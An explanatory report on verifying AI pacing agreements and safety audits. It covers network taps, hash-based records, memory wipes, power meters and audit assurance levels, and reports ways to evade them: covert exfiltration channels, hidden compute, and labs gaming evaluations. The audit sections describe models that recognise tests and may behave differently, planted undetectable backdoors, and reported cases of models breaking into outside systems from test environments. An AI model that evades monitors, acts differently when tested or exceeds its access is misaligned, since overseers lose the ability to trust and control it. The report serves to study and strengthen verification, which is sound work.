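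Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that the boundary of capabilities work is fuzzy. They look for a definition that reasonable experts would apply the same way and that would still slow progress if labs relabeled their projects. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds up AI. They pay little attention to activities that use little computing power.

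Westover and Sheffield reject the simplest definition of capabilities work, which would count everything a lab does, because they want labs to be able to use the remaining compute for safety, and because serving customers spreads access to AI and knowledge of what it can do. If their definition proves too hard to apply, they would consider also counting narrow safety research or narrow product development as capabilities work.

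Under a cap, counting too much work as capabilities research forces useful safety research to compete with capabilities research for the same allowance. The policy itself also depends on how much safety work advances capabilities. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model of a lab's computing and finds that committing compute to safety work before anyone knows how useful that work will be has little downside, unless it also advances capabilities.

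In the example lab, research and development takes 68% of the compute. If two honest reviewers disagreed about how to classify a tenth of that, their totals could differ by almost seven percentage points, which is more than the 6% error. The estimate therefore needs a definition that leaves few doubtful cases, or a rule for classifying them consistently.

An auditor can at least concentrate on the largest jobs, as AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests for international inspectors. A standing panel could publish its decisions on disputed projects, with trade secrets removed, so that labs would know how it would treat similar work. These decisions would still be judgments, and the panel's independence would matter more than the cryptography it used.

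### Objections and the labs' response

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on verification between hostile states, argues that totals such as the ratio of training to inference reveal too little about covert development, and calls for tamper-resistant evidence of individual workloads. This is a strong objection to the public figures alone, since a forbidden project can be counted under a permitted category. Dean and Larsen's auditors would also see the records of individual jobs, but the lab produces those records itself, and a rival state would want evidence from a device the lab doesn't control.

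Others doubt that there is an agreed policy to verify. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice and that many of the proposed mechanisms are flawed. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes shifting resources away from risky kinds of automated AI research only after a risk threshold is passed. This would narrow the restrictions, but someone would still have to identify which jobs belonged to those kinds of research.

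The closest thing to a lab's response is an essay on pacing by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 30 November 2026. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that Amodei prefers blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security, whereas the AI Futures Project prefers caps on research computing. Amodei also proposes that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait.

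Lifland estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The one-year delay claimed for the 15% cap concerns a different milestone, so the two estimates aren't directly comparable, and both come from the group that proposed the cap. The waiting period would also need something like the accounts, because an auditor would have to establish that no internal research job had used the new model. Outside evaluators could check this if they had roughly the same access as employees, as Amodei proposes.

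Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. Liability for a false report is different because a regulator could enforce it before anyone was harmed.

Labs could start with a much simpler figure. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, urges them to publish how much computing they used to train each model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has promised to be "extremely transparent". The companies already know these numbers and would not have to sort their research by purpose to publish them, though they would have to agree on what counts as training.

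## Network taps on data centers: showing a rival that nothing else ran

A rival state is unlikely to trust chip-hours that a lab logs on its own machines, but it might trust evidence from a tap on the data center's network connection. Undeclared work is usually of little use until its results leave the data center, and in a sealed building they can leave only through that connection. The tap could fingerprint everything that passes. If the prover can later show that permitted work produced all of that traffic, the traffic has little room to carry the results of anything else.

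Cankaya and colleagues developed this approach in 2026. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes the tap, and Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes the system around it.

### One record, from the cable to the answer

Suppose a customer asks a model a question and gets an answer of 600 tokens. In the system overview, the record of that answer goes through six stages:

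1. The question and answer pass through the tap, mixed with thousands of others and with file transfers and maintenance traffic. The tap can't tell them apart. It hashes the stream in fixed groups of packets.
2. The tap sends only the hashes to the verifier. The prover gets a copy and compares it with hashes of its own recording, to make sure the tap has sent nothing else.
3. The prover stores the plaintext (the readable traffic). It also writes a manifest, which states which hashes belong to which answer, and notes the settings needed to repeat the work.
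4. Weeks later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. It sends its choice over a one-way link to a sealed evaluation site inside the prover's data center.
5. The prover delivers the matching plaintext to the site, where the prover, the verifier and a third party each have a small cluster of computers. Each cluster checks the plaintext against the hashes, runs the model again and compares the work with the rules.
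6. If the clusters agree, a short message in an agreed format leaves the site. When everything is in order, it may contain only the hashes that the verifier asked about.

The prover fails the challenge if it can't produce plaintext that matches the hash. If the plaintext matches but the second run gives a different answer, the two sides have to find out whether the prover lied or a machine failed.

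If the clusters disagree, no message leaves the site. A malicious verifier could make its own cluster disagree on purpose and learn one bit about the secret data from the missing message. The two sides would therefore agree on how many disagreements to tolerate.

Nuclear inspectors have worked with similar sites. CIVET, a system for checking warheads, analyzes their radiation on simple hardware with software that both sides developed, and shows the inspectors only a pass or a fail. Inspection is harder at an AI site because, although checking a model against an approved list is mechanical, deciding whether an answer helped somebody with a forbidden project takes judgment. The system overview would leave that judgment to AI inspectors, which could raise false alarms or follow instructions hidden in the text.

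Hashes can also reveal short texts. A model chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 200,000, so if each hash covered one token in an otherwise predictable packet, the verifier could hash every possible token and find the one that matches. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialized chip could guess meaningful phrases of up to about seven tokens within a month. They suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time, or hashing about 100 packets together.

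### Avoiding a chip that both sides must trust

The tap handles the prover's secrets, yet the verifier has to believe its output. One solution would be a chip that both sides have inspected, but the system overview advises against trying to build one. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its transistors, which adds no parts and is almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Arms-control researchers spent three decades on electronics that two rival states could trust, and got no further than extremely simple chips.

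In Cankaya's designs, the only parts that both sides must trust contain no logic. A passive splitter, for example, consists of glass fibers fused together so that light from one cable continues into two, and inspectors can examine it under a microscope. A splitter on the tap's output sends the prover the same data that the verifier receives.

The tap could still hide messages in the timing or brightness of its light, so the prover puts its own relay on the line. The relay reads the hashes and sends them on as new light signals with its own timing. Because the relay could change the hashes, a second splitter behind it returns a copy to the verifier's device. Each side checks the other's processor with its own, so neither has to rely on a processor its rival made.

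Random numbers need a different solution. Network connections have technical fields that a computer can fill in freely. When a data center opens a connection, it may choose among about 28,000 port numbers, and that choice could carry almost 15 bits of hidden information. The device around the tap therefore overwrites such fields with random numbers. But whoever supplied those numbers could hide messages in them too, so the two sides generate them with a joint coin-flip:

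- Each side's device picks a secret number and commits to it.
- Once both have committed, both reveal their numbers.
- The device combines them by writing a 1 wherever the two differ. If the prover's number is 1011 and the verifier's is 0110, the result is 1101.

Neither side can steer the result, because it fixed its own number before it saw the other's.

The evaluation site also needs fast chips to run the model, and the verifier may have none of its own. In that case, a small, simple device that the verifier trusts could pass the inputs to an untrusted fast chip but withhold the recorded output, so that the chip can't produce a match by copying it.

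### Bounding unexplained information

A tap can limit how much of a secret job's results get out, though it can't stop the job from running. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a way to measure that limit. The verifier picks an output at random, and the prover has to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs would have predicted it well.

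Information theory measures the unpredicted part in bits. If the permitted computation gives a token the probability *p*, the token contains

−log₂(*p*)

bits that the computation doesn't explain. A token that was certain contains none, one with a probability of 1/2 contains one bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 contains ten. To send out the results of undeclared work, the prover would have to change some tokens to ones that the permitted computation did not predict, which would raise the total.

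Without any check, a token from a vocabulary of 152,000 can carry about 17 bits. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes re-running a random sample of logged answers with the original random seed. From its results, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token would remain unexplained. For a site with 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, this comes to

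200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, a one-terabyte model could leave the data center in less than three days. This is a worst case, in which every chip serves customers and the prover controls all the answers. Bit-exact recomputation could reduce the 0.1 bits to almost zero.

Much slower channels would then remain. A prover could send information by choosing when connections break off, and blame the breaks on faulty hardware. At the normal failure rate, about 96 a day for 200,000 chips, this would carry around 1,000 bits a day. Sending a model that way would take millions of years, but sending an encryption key would take only a few hours. The verification method is therefore much better at catching a secret training run than at catching a secret calculation with a short answer.

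### Three ways to recompute in confidence

To find out how well a permitted computation predicts an output, somebody has to repeat the computation on confidential data. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* names three ways to do it:

| Method | What protects the prover's secrets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The prover recomputes inside an enclosure that the verifier controls | Only the prover's machine handles the data | The verifier can't see which program ran |
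| The verifier recomputes inside an enclosure that the prover controls | The enclosure, which lets only a short answer out | Even a small leak may matter |
| The prover supplies a zero-knowledge proof | Mathematics | Proofs take a lot of computing |

If the prover's machine does the work, the verifier can measure only what is visible from outside, such as how much data went in and how long the job took, so the verifier needs a rule it can check from those measurements alone.

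A verifier that uses its own machine knows which program ran, but the prover must then let a rival's computer process its weights. According to the system overview, shielding could plausibly limit leaks to about a kilobit per second. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak, but a ten-kilobyte description of a new training method would take only 80 seconds. The overview therefore calls for stricter shielding at the evaluation site than in the rest of the data center.

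Zero-knowledge proofs avoid both problems, and proving only a sample of requests reduces the computation needed. At the speed of zkLLM, one of the earlier proof systems, a state with 200,000 chips could set aside 100 of them and produce about 11,000 proofs a day for a 13-billion-parameter model. If no proof failed that day, the state would have shown with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. The overview estimates that a model 100 times as large would need 1,000 chips for the same result. However, zkLLM works on a whole-number copy of the model, so it can't confirm the chips' exact output.

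Cankaya has since called this version of the overview outdated, because zero-knowledge proofs are closer to practical use than it assumed. These proofs could replace the sealed evaluation site, the part of the design that needs the most guarding. Cankaya also sees promise in ways of collecting evidence that are less invasive than taps.

### Wiping the memory

A prover could also leave its undeclared results inside the data center and add to them over many nights. Regular memory wipes would limit this. *Memory Wipes*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, reports tests of a method that doesn't require the verifier to trust the machine it is wiping.

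The verifier sends the machine a seed, which the machine uses to calculate enough random-looking numbers to fill its entire memory. The verifier then asks for the numbers at randomly chosen locations. If the machine had kept something else in one of those locations, it would have to recalculate the missing number before a deadline, and each number depends on a long chain of others. In the test, the deadline was one millisecond, enough time for the processor to calculate about 41,000 hashes. Amodo built the chains so that recalculating any number the verifier might ask for takes at least 65,536 hashes.

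At first, filling 130 gigabytes would have taken 61 hours, because the processor had to calculate about 2,000 times as many numbers as it stored. Dividing the memory into chunks made the method much faster. Amodo Design estimates that filling one tray of GB200s, a recent Nvidia system, would take 43 minutes, excluding the disks.

Disks are the bottleneck in a wipe. The test drive was advertised at 4,000 megabytes per second but averaged about 160 over a full terabyte. Wiping a GB200 system's 15 terabytes of disk space could take more than 24 hours. Both GB200 figures are extrapolations from smaller tests.

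A 43-minute wipe every day would take up 3% of the chips' working time, which the parties to a treaty might accept. But the disks can hold 15 terabytes, enough for about seven copies of a trillion-parameter model, so they would have to sit outside the racks, where a tap could record what the chips read and write. Amodo expects less than one gigabyte to remain unwiped if the machine runs a minimal operating system. But it has not yet worked out how to include the graphics-chip drivers in such a small system, or how to wipe network switches, which also have memory.

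### What a power meter can rule out

Every calculation uses energy, so a meter on the power cable might reveal undeclared work without access to the data. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* calculates that, in the worst case, such a meter could miss hidden work amounting to 116% of what the chip can do in the declared number format.

The figure comes from measurements on Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Suppose the prover declares that the chip was 42% busy, or 131 trillion operations in one second. Depending mainly on the numbers being multiplied, each operation costs between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The declared work could therefore have used anything from 144 to 287 joules, a difference of 143. The power for everything besides calculation is also uncertain by 41 watts, which adds 41 joules. The cheapest operations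 the researchers measured cost 0.51 picojoules, so the unexplained 184 joules could pay for

184 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 361 trillion operations

and 361 is 1.16 times 312. The hidden work can exceed 100% because it may use a shorter number format that runs twice as fast. It would also just fit into the 58% of the second that the declared work leaves free.

The bound assumes that everything favors the prover at once, and the researchers don't show that any real schedule achieves this. In their own experiment, a run with hidden work worth 41% of the chip's capacity used the same total energy as an honest run. The true worst case for this chip is therefore between 41% and 116% of its capacity.

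The bound falls if the verifier knows more:

| What the verifier knows or assumes, in addition to the row above | Bound |
|---|---|
| The declared work used the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The energy the declared work needs, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| The hidden work resembles one of two language-model workloads that the researchers measured | 0.071 |
| The chip was already in use, so it drew more than a cold chip | 0.059 |

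The second row depends on observing the clock speed in a way the prover can't manipulate, and nobody can deploy a method for this yet. Without one, the bound stays near 1 even if the verifier re-runs the work. The third row excludes the least demanding operations, which multiply zeros and compute nothing useful, but other useful work may be less demanding than the two workloads in the test.

The measurements also come from single chips of one type, taken through the chips' own energy counters. If the lowest bound held for a whole site with 100,000 chips, the undetected work could equal the output of 5,900 of them. That is 5.9% of the site's output, almost the same as the 6% error that Dean and Larsen hope to achieve with audited accounts.

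A power meter is not much better at confirming that a chip was idle. Idle power varied so much that, by the study's formula, a chip declared idle could still be doing about a quarter of its normal work. Power readings are cheap supporting evidence, but a treaty couldn't depend on them.

### Working parts and untested systems

Most parts of a tap are familiar. The German stock exchange used 60 commercial devices to record and timestamp its network traffic, and researchers have built a switch that removes hidden messages from packets at 100 gigabits per second. Nobody has combined these parts into the device that Cankaya and colleagues describe. They estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months, and that the parts would cost less than the team's time.

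Storage would also be affordable. For a site with 100,000 chips, a year of plaintext is estimated at 1,260 petabytes at most, which would need hard drives worth about €22.5 million. That is less than 1% of the cost of the site, and better data formats could reduce the volume by several orders of magnitude. The system overview sets a target of keeping the whole system below 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors, and ideally below 1%. It gives no full estimate for the shielding, guards and evaluation sites, which might well cost more than the taps.

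Two companies are building pilots. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a system that combines taps with approximate recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to break the equipment and publishes its findings, including the failures. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project with targets such as detecting when somebody moves a chip or sends more network traffic than the rules allow. The startup notes that such hostile testing is among the least developed parts of the field.

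Nobody has yet built the sealed evaluation site with three rival clusters, or a tap that has withstood a serious attack by a state.

### Inference only, or training too?

Taps are easiest to use in data centers that only run finished models. A few hundred chips can serve a model by themselves, so the taps need to cover only the slow links that carry text. Chips in a training run constantly exchange huge sets of numbers, so to monitor training, a verifier would have to treat the whole cluster as one sealed unit or tap the much faster links inside it.

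This is one reason to permit only inference, at least at first. Another is that inference looks different from training to an outside observer. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* argues that inference, unlike frontier training, can naturally be divided into small, separate jobs. A request with a million tokens is a few megabytes of text, and the answer depends only on that text and a fixed model. A training step depends on everything the model learned in earlier steps, so training a trillion-parameter model means carrying 10 terabytes or more from one step to the next. A verifier could therefore check the size of each job without learning what it contains, which would solve the problem of the prover recomputing on its own machine.

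The AI Futures Project has proposed an additional physical barrier: removing the fast network between racks and limiting the slower one. If each rack could send only 10 megabytes per second, that would be plenty for text, but sending a one-terabyte model update would take more than a day.

Decentralized compute networks have weakened this argument. Their participants have slow internet connections, so the networks developed training methods that need little communication. The participants who trained the 72-billion-parameter model Covenant-72B compressed their updates 146-fold and exchanged them only every 30 steps. If this method worked for a model with a trillion parameters, each exchange would take about 46 minutes at 10 megabytes per second. If 30 steps took five minutes, the limit would slow training about tenfold, far less than you would expect from the speed of the link. However, nobody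 has shown that the method works at that size, and regular memory wipes would make it harder to use.

Reinforcement learning weakens the argument further, because most of its computation can be inference, as in INTELLECT-2. A state could use its monitored data centers to generate the answers a model trains on, and update the weights in a small hidden cluster. A list of approved models would help, because the state could not load each new version onto the monitored chips, but the hidden cluster could still train on answers from an approved model.

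An inference-only rule would also stop researchers from training models for medicine or weather forecasting in the monitored data centers, and developers from retraining a model to fix a dangerous flaw. Much safety research involves training too. A state that considered the rule too restrictive might not sign, or might have more reason to cheat.

Permitting verified training would avoid these drawbacks, but tools such as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' zero-knowledge design are still years from use. The parties would also have to agree on which training to permit, whereas an inference-only rule mainly requires them to agree on a list of models. Cankaya would start with inference and rely on audits of finished models until training verification is ready. A treaty could also allow training at a few heavily guarded sites while most data centers ran approved models behind taps. This seems the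 most workable compromise because the expensive checks would cover only a small share of the chips.

### Seven inspections or three

A verifier can use statistics to work out how many random checks it needs, but governments may settle the number on other grounds. In early 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could pick up underground explosions but couldn't always distinguish small ones from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. They had once asked for about 20 visits a year and were now prepared to accept seven. The Soviet government, which suspected the visits were a cover for spying, offered no more than three. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and left underground tests legal.

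Neither seven nor three visits would have made a good random sample. If one of 100 suspicious tremors was a secret test, seven random visits would have had a 7% chance of finding it, and three a 3% chance. Inspectors could have improved the odds by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but the negotiators were really arguing about how many foreigners a government would let in.

Taps avoid much of this problem. A challenge to a stored record requires no visit, and 3,000 challenges reveal hardly more than 300, so a state has less reason to haggle over the number. States would probably still haggle over how many visits to allow for tasks that require them, such as opening a rack, investigating a mismatch or searching a building that the other side says is a warehouse.

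The results of sampling may also be hard to defend in a parliament. The system overview assumes about 17 billion requests a day for a fleet of 200,000 chips. Even if all 11,000 proofs in a day pass, almost 5 million of those requests could still have broken the rules without contradicting the 95% finding. This may satisfy an engineer that no large violation took place, but an opponent of the treaty will quote the 5 million. Distrust is already high. When asked in May 2025 about pausing dangerous AI development, US Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause.

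Joint experiments could help before there is a treaty. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site to compare their methods, and two years later the two states ratified a treaty limiting the size of underground tests. Amodo Design cites this experiment as a model for AI. In a modest equivalent, each side would install a tap on one of the other's servers and try to defeat it.

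### Data centers without a tap

Network taps can monitor only the data centers that the verifier knows about, and better taps could make hidden ones more attractive to a state that wants to cheat.

A country could complete a large training run on a small undeclared share of its chips. Suppose it has 10 million chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. If it hid 1% of them, those 100,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month. If it hid only 0.1%, the same run would take about ten months. The AI Futures Project considers 0.1% of the world's computing power an optimistic estimate of how much would escape monitoring.

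Inspectors would therefore need an independent count of the chips, like the directory in Shavit's proposal. Factories burn a unique number into every modern processor. Cankaya proposes that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, commit to its list of these numbers now, which would cost almost nothing. The list could stay secret until inspectors needed to compare it with the chips they found in declared data centers. Inspectors could then tell which chips were missing but not where they were, and the list would not cover chips that a state makes in its own factories.

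A large secret data center would be hard to hide. With servers and cooling, 100,000 chips draw about 140 megawatts, which requires power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can see. If the same chips were split among 100 buildings, each building would draw about 1.4 megawatts, roughly as much as an ordinary company data center. The chips could still train one model together by using methods that need little communication between buildings. A rival would have to rely on chip records, its intelligence services and employees willing to talk to find them.

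## Third-party safety audits: proving properties of a model

Network taps and chip records help a verifier establish what a data center did. Six American companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Those auditors will instead have to judge whether the companies keep their most capable models under control.

The agreement behind these appointments is the two-page accord of 29 September. Besides President Trump, the signatories were Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Sundar Pichai (Google), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Greg Brockman (OpenAI) and Elon Musk. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, has Musk signing for xAI, while the December announcement lists SpaceX. Each company undertakes to set up four layers of control:

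1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

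When the words about breaking into systems were written, Anthropic had recently reported four cases in which its models got into other organizations' systems from a test environment, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed test incidents of their own.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published those that Stan lists:

| Deadline | What each company has undertaken |
|---|---|
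| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards for the controls the auditors will check. There is no deadline for finishing an audit. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls must cover, and that the companies only "will aim" to meet the commitments.

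Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes a clause that has auditors assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The clause doesn't specify what the auditors may see, who counts as independent or whether anyone will publish the findings. An auditor could also truthfully report that every control operates as intended even if the company designed the controls to do very little.

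Legislators are working on firmer versions of these audits. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as letting companies design and disclose their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that two of the three main bills in Congress would rely on independent verification organizations, and the third would put government evaluators inside the companies. All of these approaches require someone to decide whether a safety claim is true.

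### Four levels of assurance

The fullest plan for such audits came out eight months before the accord. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have deep and secure access to information that isn't public. Several of the authors work for organizations that evaluate AI models, so they would gain from the demand, but they are also unusually frank about what an audit can't yet do. They sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

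| Level | Duration | Typical access | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Possible, with pilots already done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to the inside of key systems; samples of training logs; records of chip use; interviews across several departments | Expected by mid-2026 |
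| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; the right to examine any area of concern | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and management | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At both levels, an auditor can find mistakes but is unlikely to detect fraud. Only AAL-4 is meant to rule out serious deception, with what they call "treaty-grade" confirmation. An audit that starts in January 2027 will therefore depend a good deal on the company's honesty, regardless of the accord's wording.

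Even so, it may do some good. Brundage and colleagues cite cases where British and American government institutes tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. A company that wants to know its models' weaknesses has good reason to give such testers access.

A larger danger is that an audit's findings are accurate for what it examined but don't hold for the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four common forms. The auditor may examine the public product while the company uses a riskier model internally. The company may change a filter, a tool or the hidden instructions after the audit without changing the weights. Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat gets the ability to run long chains of actions. And the company may protect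 its public service well but store the weights insecurely, so a thief could run the model without any of its safeguards.

### From one answer to every answer

Beneath these practical problems is a logical one. Let *f* be a model whose weights the lab has committed to. An execution proof, whether it comes from re-execution, an enclave or a zero-knowledge proof, establishes that

*y* = *f*(*x*)

for one input *x*. A typical safety claim has the form

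for every *x* in *X*, *f*(*x*) is acceptable

where *X* is the set of all inputs the model might receive. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, there are about 10^5,301 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Part of *X* is also unknown at the time of the audit, since it includes documents nobody has written and software tools nobody has built. "Acceptable" is a judgment, too, and two experts may disagree on it.

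Other safety claims are about the company rather than *f*, such as whether its locks, passwords and staff would stop an outsider from stealing the weights, and whether its managers would hold back a dangerous model.

Since nobody can test every input, auditors test a sample. Suppose a lab proves that its model answered 1,000 randomly drawn test questions without a single failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)^1000. That chance falls below 5% once *p* exceeds

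1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.3%

so the test supports a failure rate below about 0.3% at 95% confidence. The general rule is 3 divided by the number of tests. To support a rate below one in a million, the model would have to pass about three million tests in a row. And 0.3% may be a lot: if 10,000 people a day asked for the kind of help the test covers, up to 30 of them could get it.

The figure also holds only if the grader catches every failure. If it misses a fifth of them, the bound rises to 0.37%. In a test of dangerous abilities, a model may pass only because the testers didn't know how to elicit those abilities.

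Above all, the bound holds only for questions sampled the same way as the test questions. It carries over to real use if no kind of request is much more common there than in the test. If some requests are up to 100 times as common, the failure rate in use could be as high as 100 × 0.3%, or 30%. If users send requests that could never have appeared in the test, the test provides no bound. Attackers look for such requests and share what they find. A weakness that shows up in one of 100,000 random prompts will hardly affect a score, but once somebody publishes the prompt, it may work for everyone who copies it.

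### Models that recognize a test

The calculation assumes that the model responds to test questions as it would to customers' questions. A similar assumption failed for Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected the official emissions test and ran the engine more cleanly while it lasted. The fraud came to light after researchers measured the exhaust on the road.

Language models can also often tell a test from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling them apart, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The human comparison group scored 0.92. Models have improved a great deal since then. A model that recognizes a test won't necessarily behave differently in it, but an auditor can't rule that out.

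Suppose a model misbehaves only when it treats a request as real, and it correctly identifies 99% of test questions as tests. Then only about ten of the 1,000 questions can reveal misbehavior, and a clean result supports the claim that the failure rate in real use is below about 30%, a hundred times the original figure.

Spot checks on real conversations are a partial remedy. If the lab has committed to each day's conversations, an auditor can draw 1,000 of them at random and have them graded on the lab's premises. The model answered those requests before anyone knew which ones the auditor would draw. The sample also comes from the real mix of requests, so if the log is complete, the bound of 0.3% applies to what customers received that day.

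Like any spot check, this works poorly for rare dangers, such as the few conversations that concern weapons. The auditor would do better to sample some conversations that the lab's filters flagged and some that they did not, in case the filters miss things. The auditor also cannot learn from past conversations what a model would do in a new situation.

### Backdoors that no test can find

Someone who trains a model can also hide a flaw in it on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that whoever trains a classifier can plant a backdoor in it. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or reject. The backdoored classifier behaves normally for everyone except the holder of a secret key, who can change the classification of any input by altering the input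 slightly.

Their first construction works for any classifier. A tester who can only send inputs and read the answers cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original, because finding one would be as hard as forging a digital signature.

In the second construction, even a tester who has all the weights and the training data can't tell whether the model has a backdoor. The proof covers only simple networks that use randomly drawn features, which are very different from frontier language models. Both results also depend on standard cryptographic assumptions. They rule out a general method for certifying, by testing, that any given model is free of backdoors, but they don't show that any lab has planted an undetectable backdoor or that every backdoor is hard to find.

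The 0.3% bound still holds for a model with such a backdoor, because a random question has practically no chance of containing the trigger, but someone with the key can include the trigger deliberately.

The second construction follows the declared procedure on the declared data and tampers only with the random numbers that the procedure uses, so an auditor who re-ran the training from the lab's own records would get a perfect match. A lab that has to prove its training was honest should therefore not choose its own random numbers. A seed from a joint coin-flip, like the one proposed for network taps, would prevent this tampering, but a lab could still teach a model a hidden behavior through the data.

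### What a certificate can establish

Execution proofs are still useful to a safety auditor. A score is evidence only if it comes from an honest test of the right model, and both conditions are claims about execution.

South and colleagues proposed certificates for this purpose in *Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models Using zkSNARKs* (2024). The lab runs its model on public test inputs and produces a zero-knowledge proof that a model with a given hash achieved the stated score. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. A customer can later ask for a proof that an answer came from a model with the same hash.

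Public questions leave two openings. The lab can train on them, and it can run the test many times in private and certify only the run it likes. If a model has a 10% chance of passing on each try, 20 tries give it an 88% chance of passing at least once. An auditor with private questions can close most of both openings by fixing the order of events:

1. The auditor commits to a bank of, say, 20,000 questions and to the rules for grading them.
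2. The lab commits to its weights and settings.
3. A public random number, which appears only now, selects 1,000 questions and fixes the random choices the model makes while answering.
4. The lab produces the answers and proves that the committed model gave them.
5. The auditor publishes the score with the hashes of the model, the settings and the question bank.

The first step also protects the lab, because an auditor who wanted to embarrass it can't write new questions after seeing how the model behaves. The auditor knows about every attempt, so the lab can't discard a bad one. But the procedure establishes only that nobody knew which 1,000 questions would come up. If the whole bank had leaked, the lab could have prepared its model for all 20,000, and no proof would show it. If the lab sees the questions, 20 audits will also use up the bank, which is one reason to keep the questions inside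 an enclave.

Proving 1,000 short texts would take about a day and a half at the speed Liang and colleagues measured for a 13-billion-parameter model. Re-running the test on a machine both sides trust would take far less computation, so most auditors of a lab will probably prefer that.

After certification, the auditor still has to confirm that the lab deploys the model that was audited. At AAL-2, Brundage and colleagues would have auditors develop statistical signatures of the model's behavior for this purpose. Commitments allow a stricter check, in which the auditor collects answers that ordinary customers received and asks the lab to show, by re-execution or proof, that the certified model produced them. By the usual spot-check arithmetic, 300 such challenges would probably expose a lab that used a different model for 1% of requests. The auditor should issue the challenges only after the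 answers have been given, because a lab that could recognize the auditor's account might give it special treatment.

A hash of the weights alone would miss changes to the filters, tools and hidden instructions, so the lab should commit to a hash of the full configuration, and the certificate should lapse when any part of it changes. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire once their assumptions no longer hold, and comparing two hashes is an easy way to detect that the configuration has changed. But products change so often that certificates might lapse every week, and the auditor would then have to judge which changes are small enough to ignore.

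### Two experts and one question

Testing is expensive when an expert must judge each answer. *Refereed Learning* (2025), by Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, shows how rival provers could reduce the number of judgments needed. Canetti had helped invent refereed delegation, the method Verde uses to check whether a program ran correctly. The paper extends this method to determining which of two models is better. A weak verifier hears from two provers, at least one of whom is honest, but does not know which.

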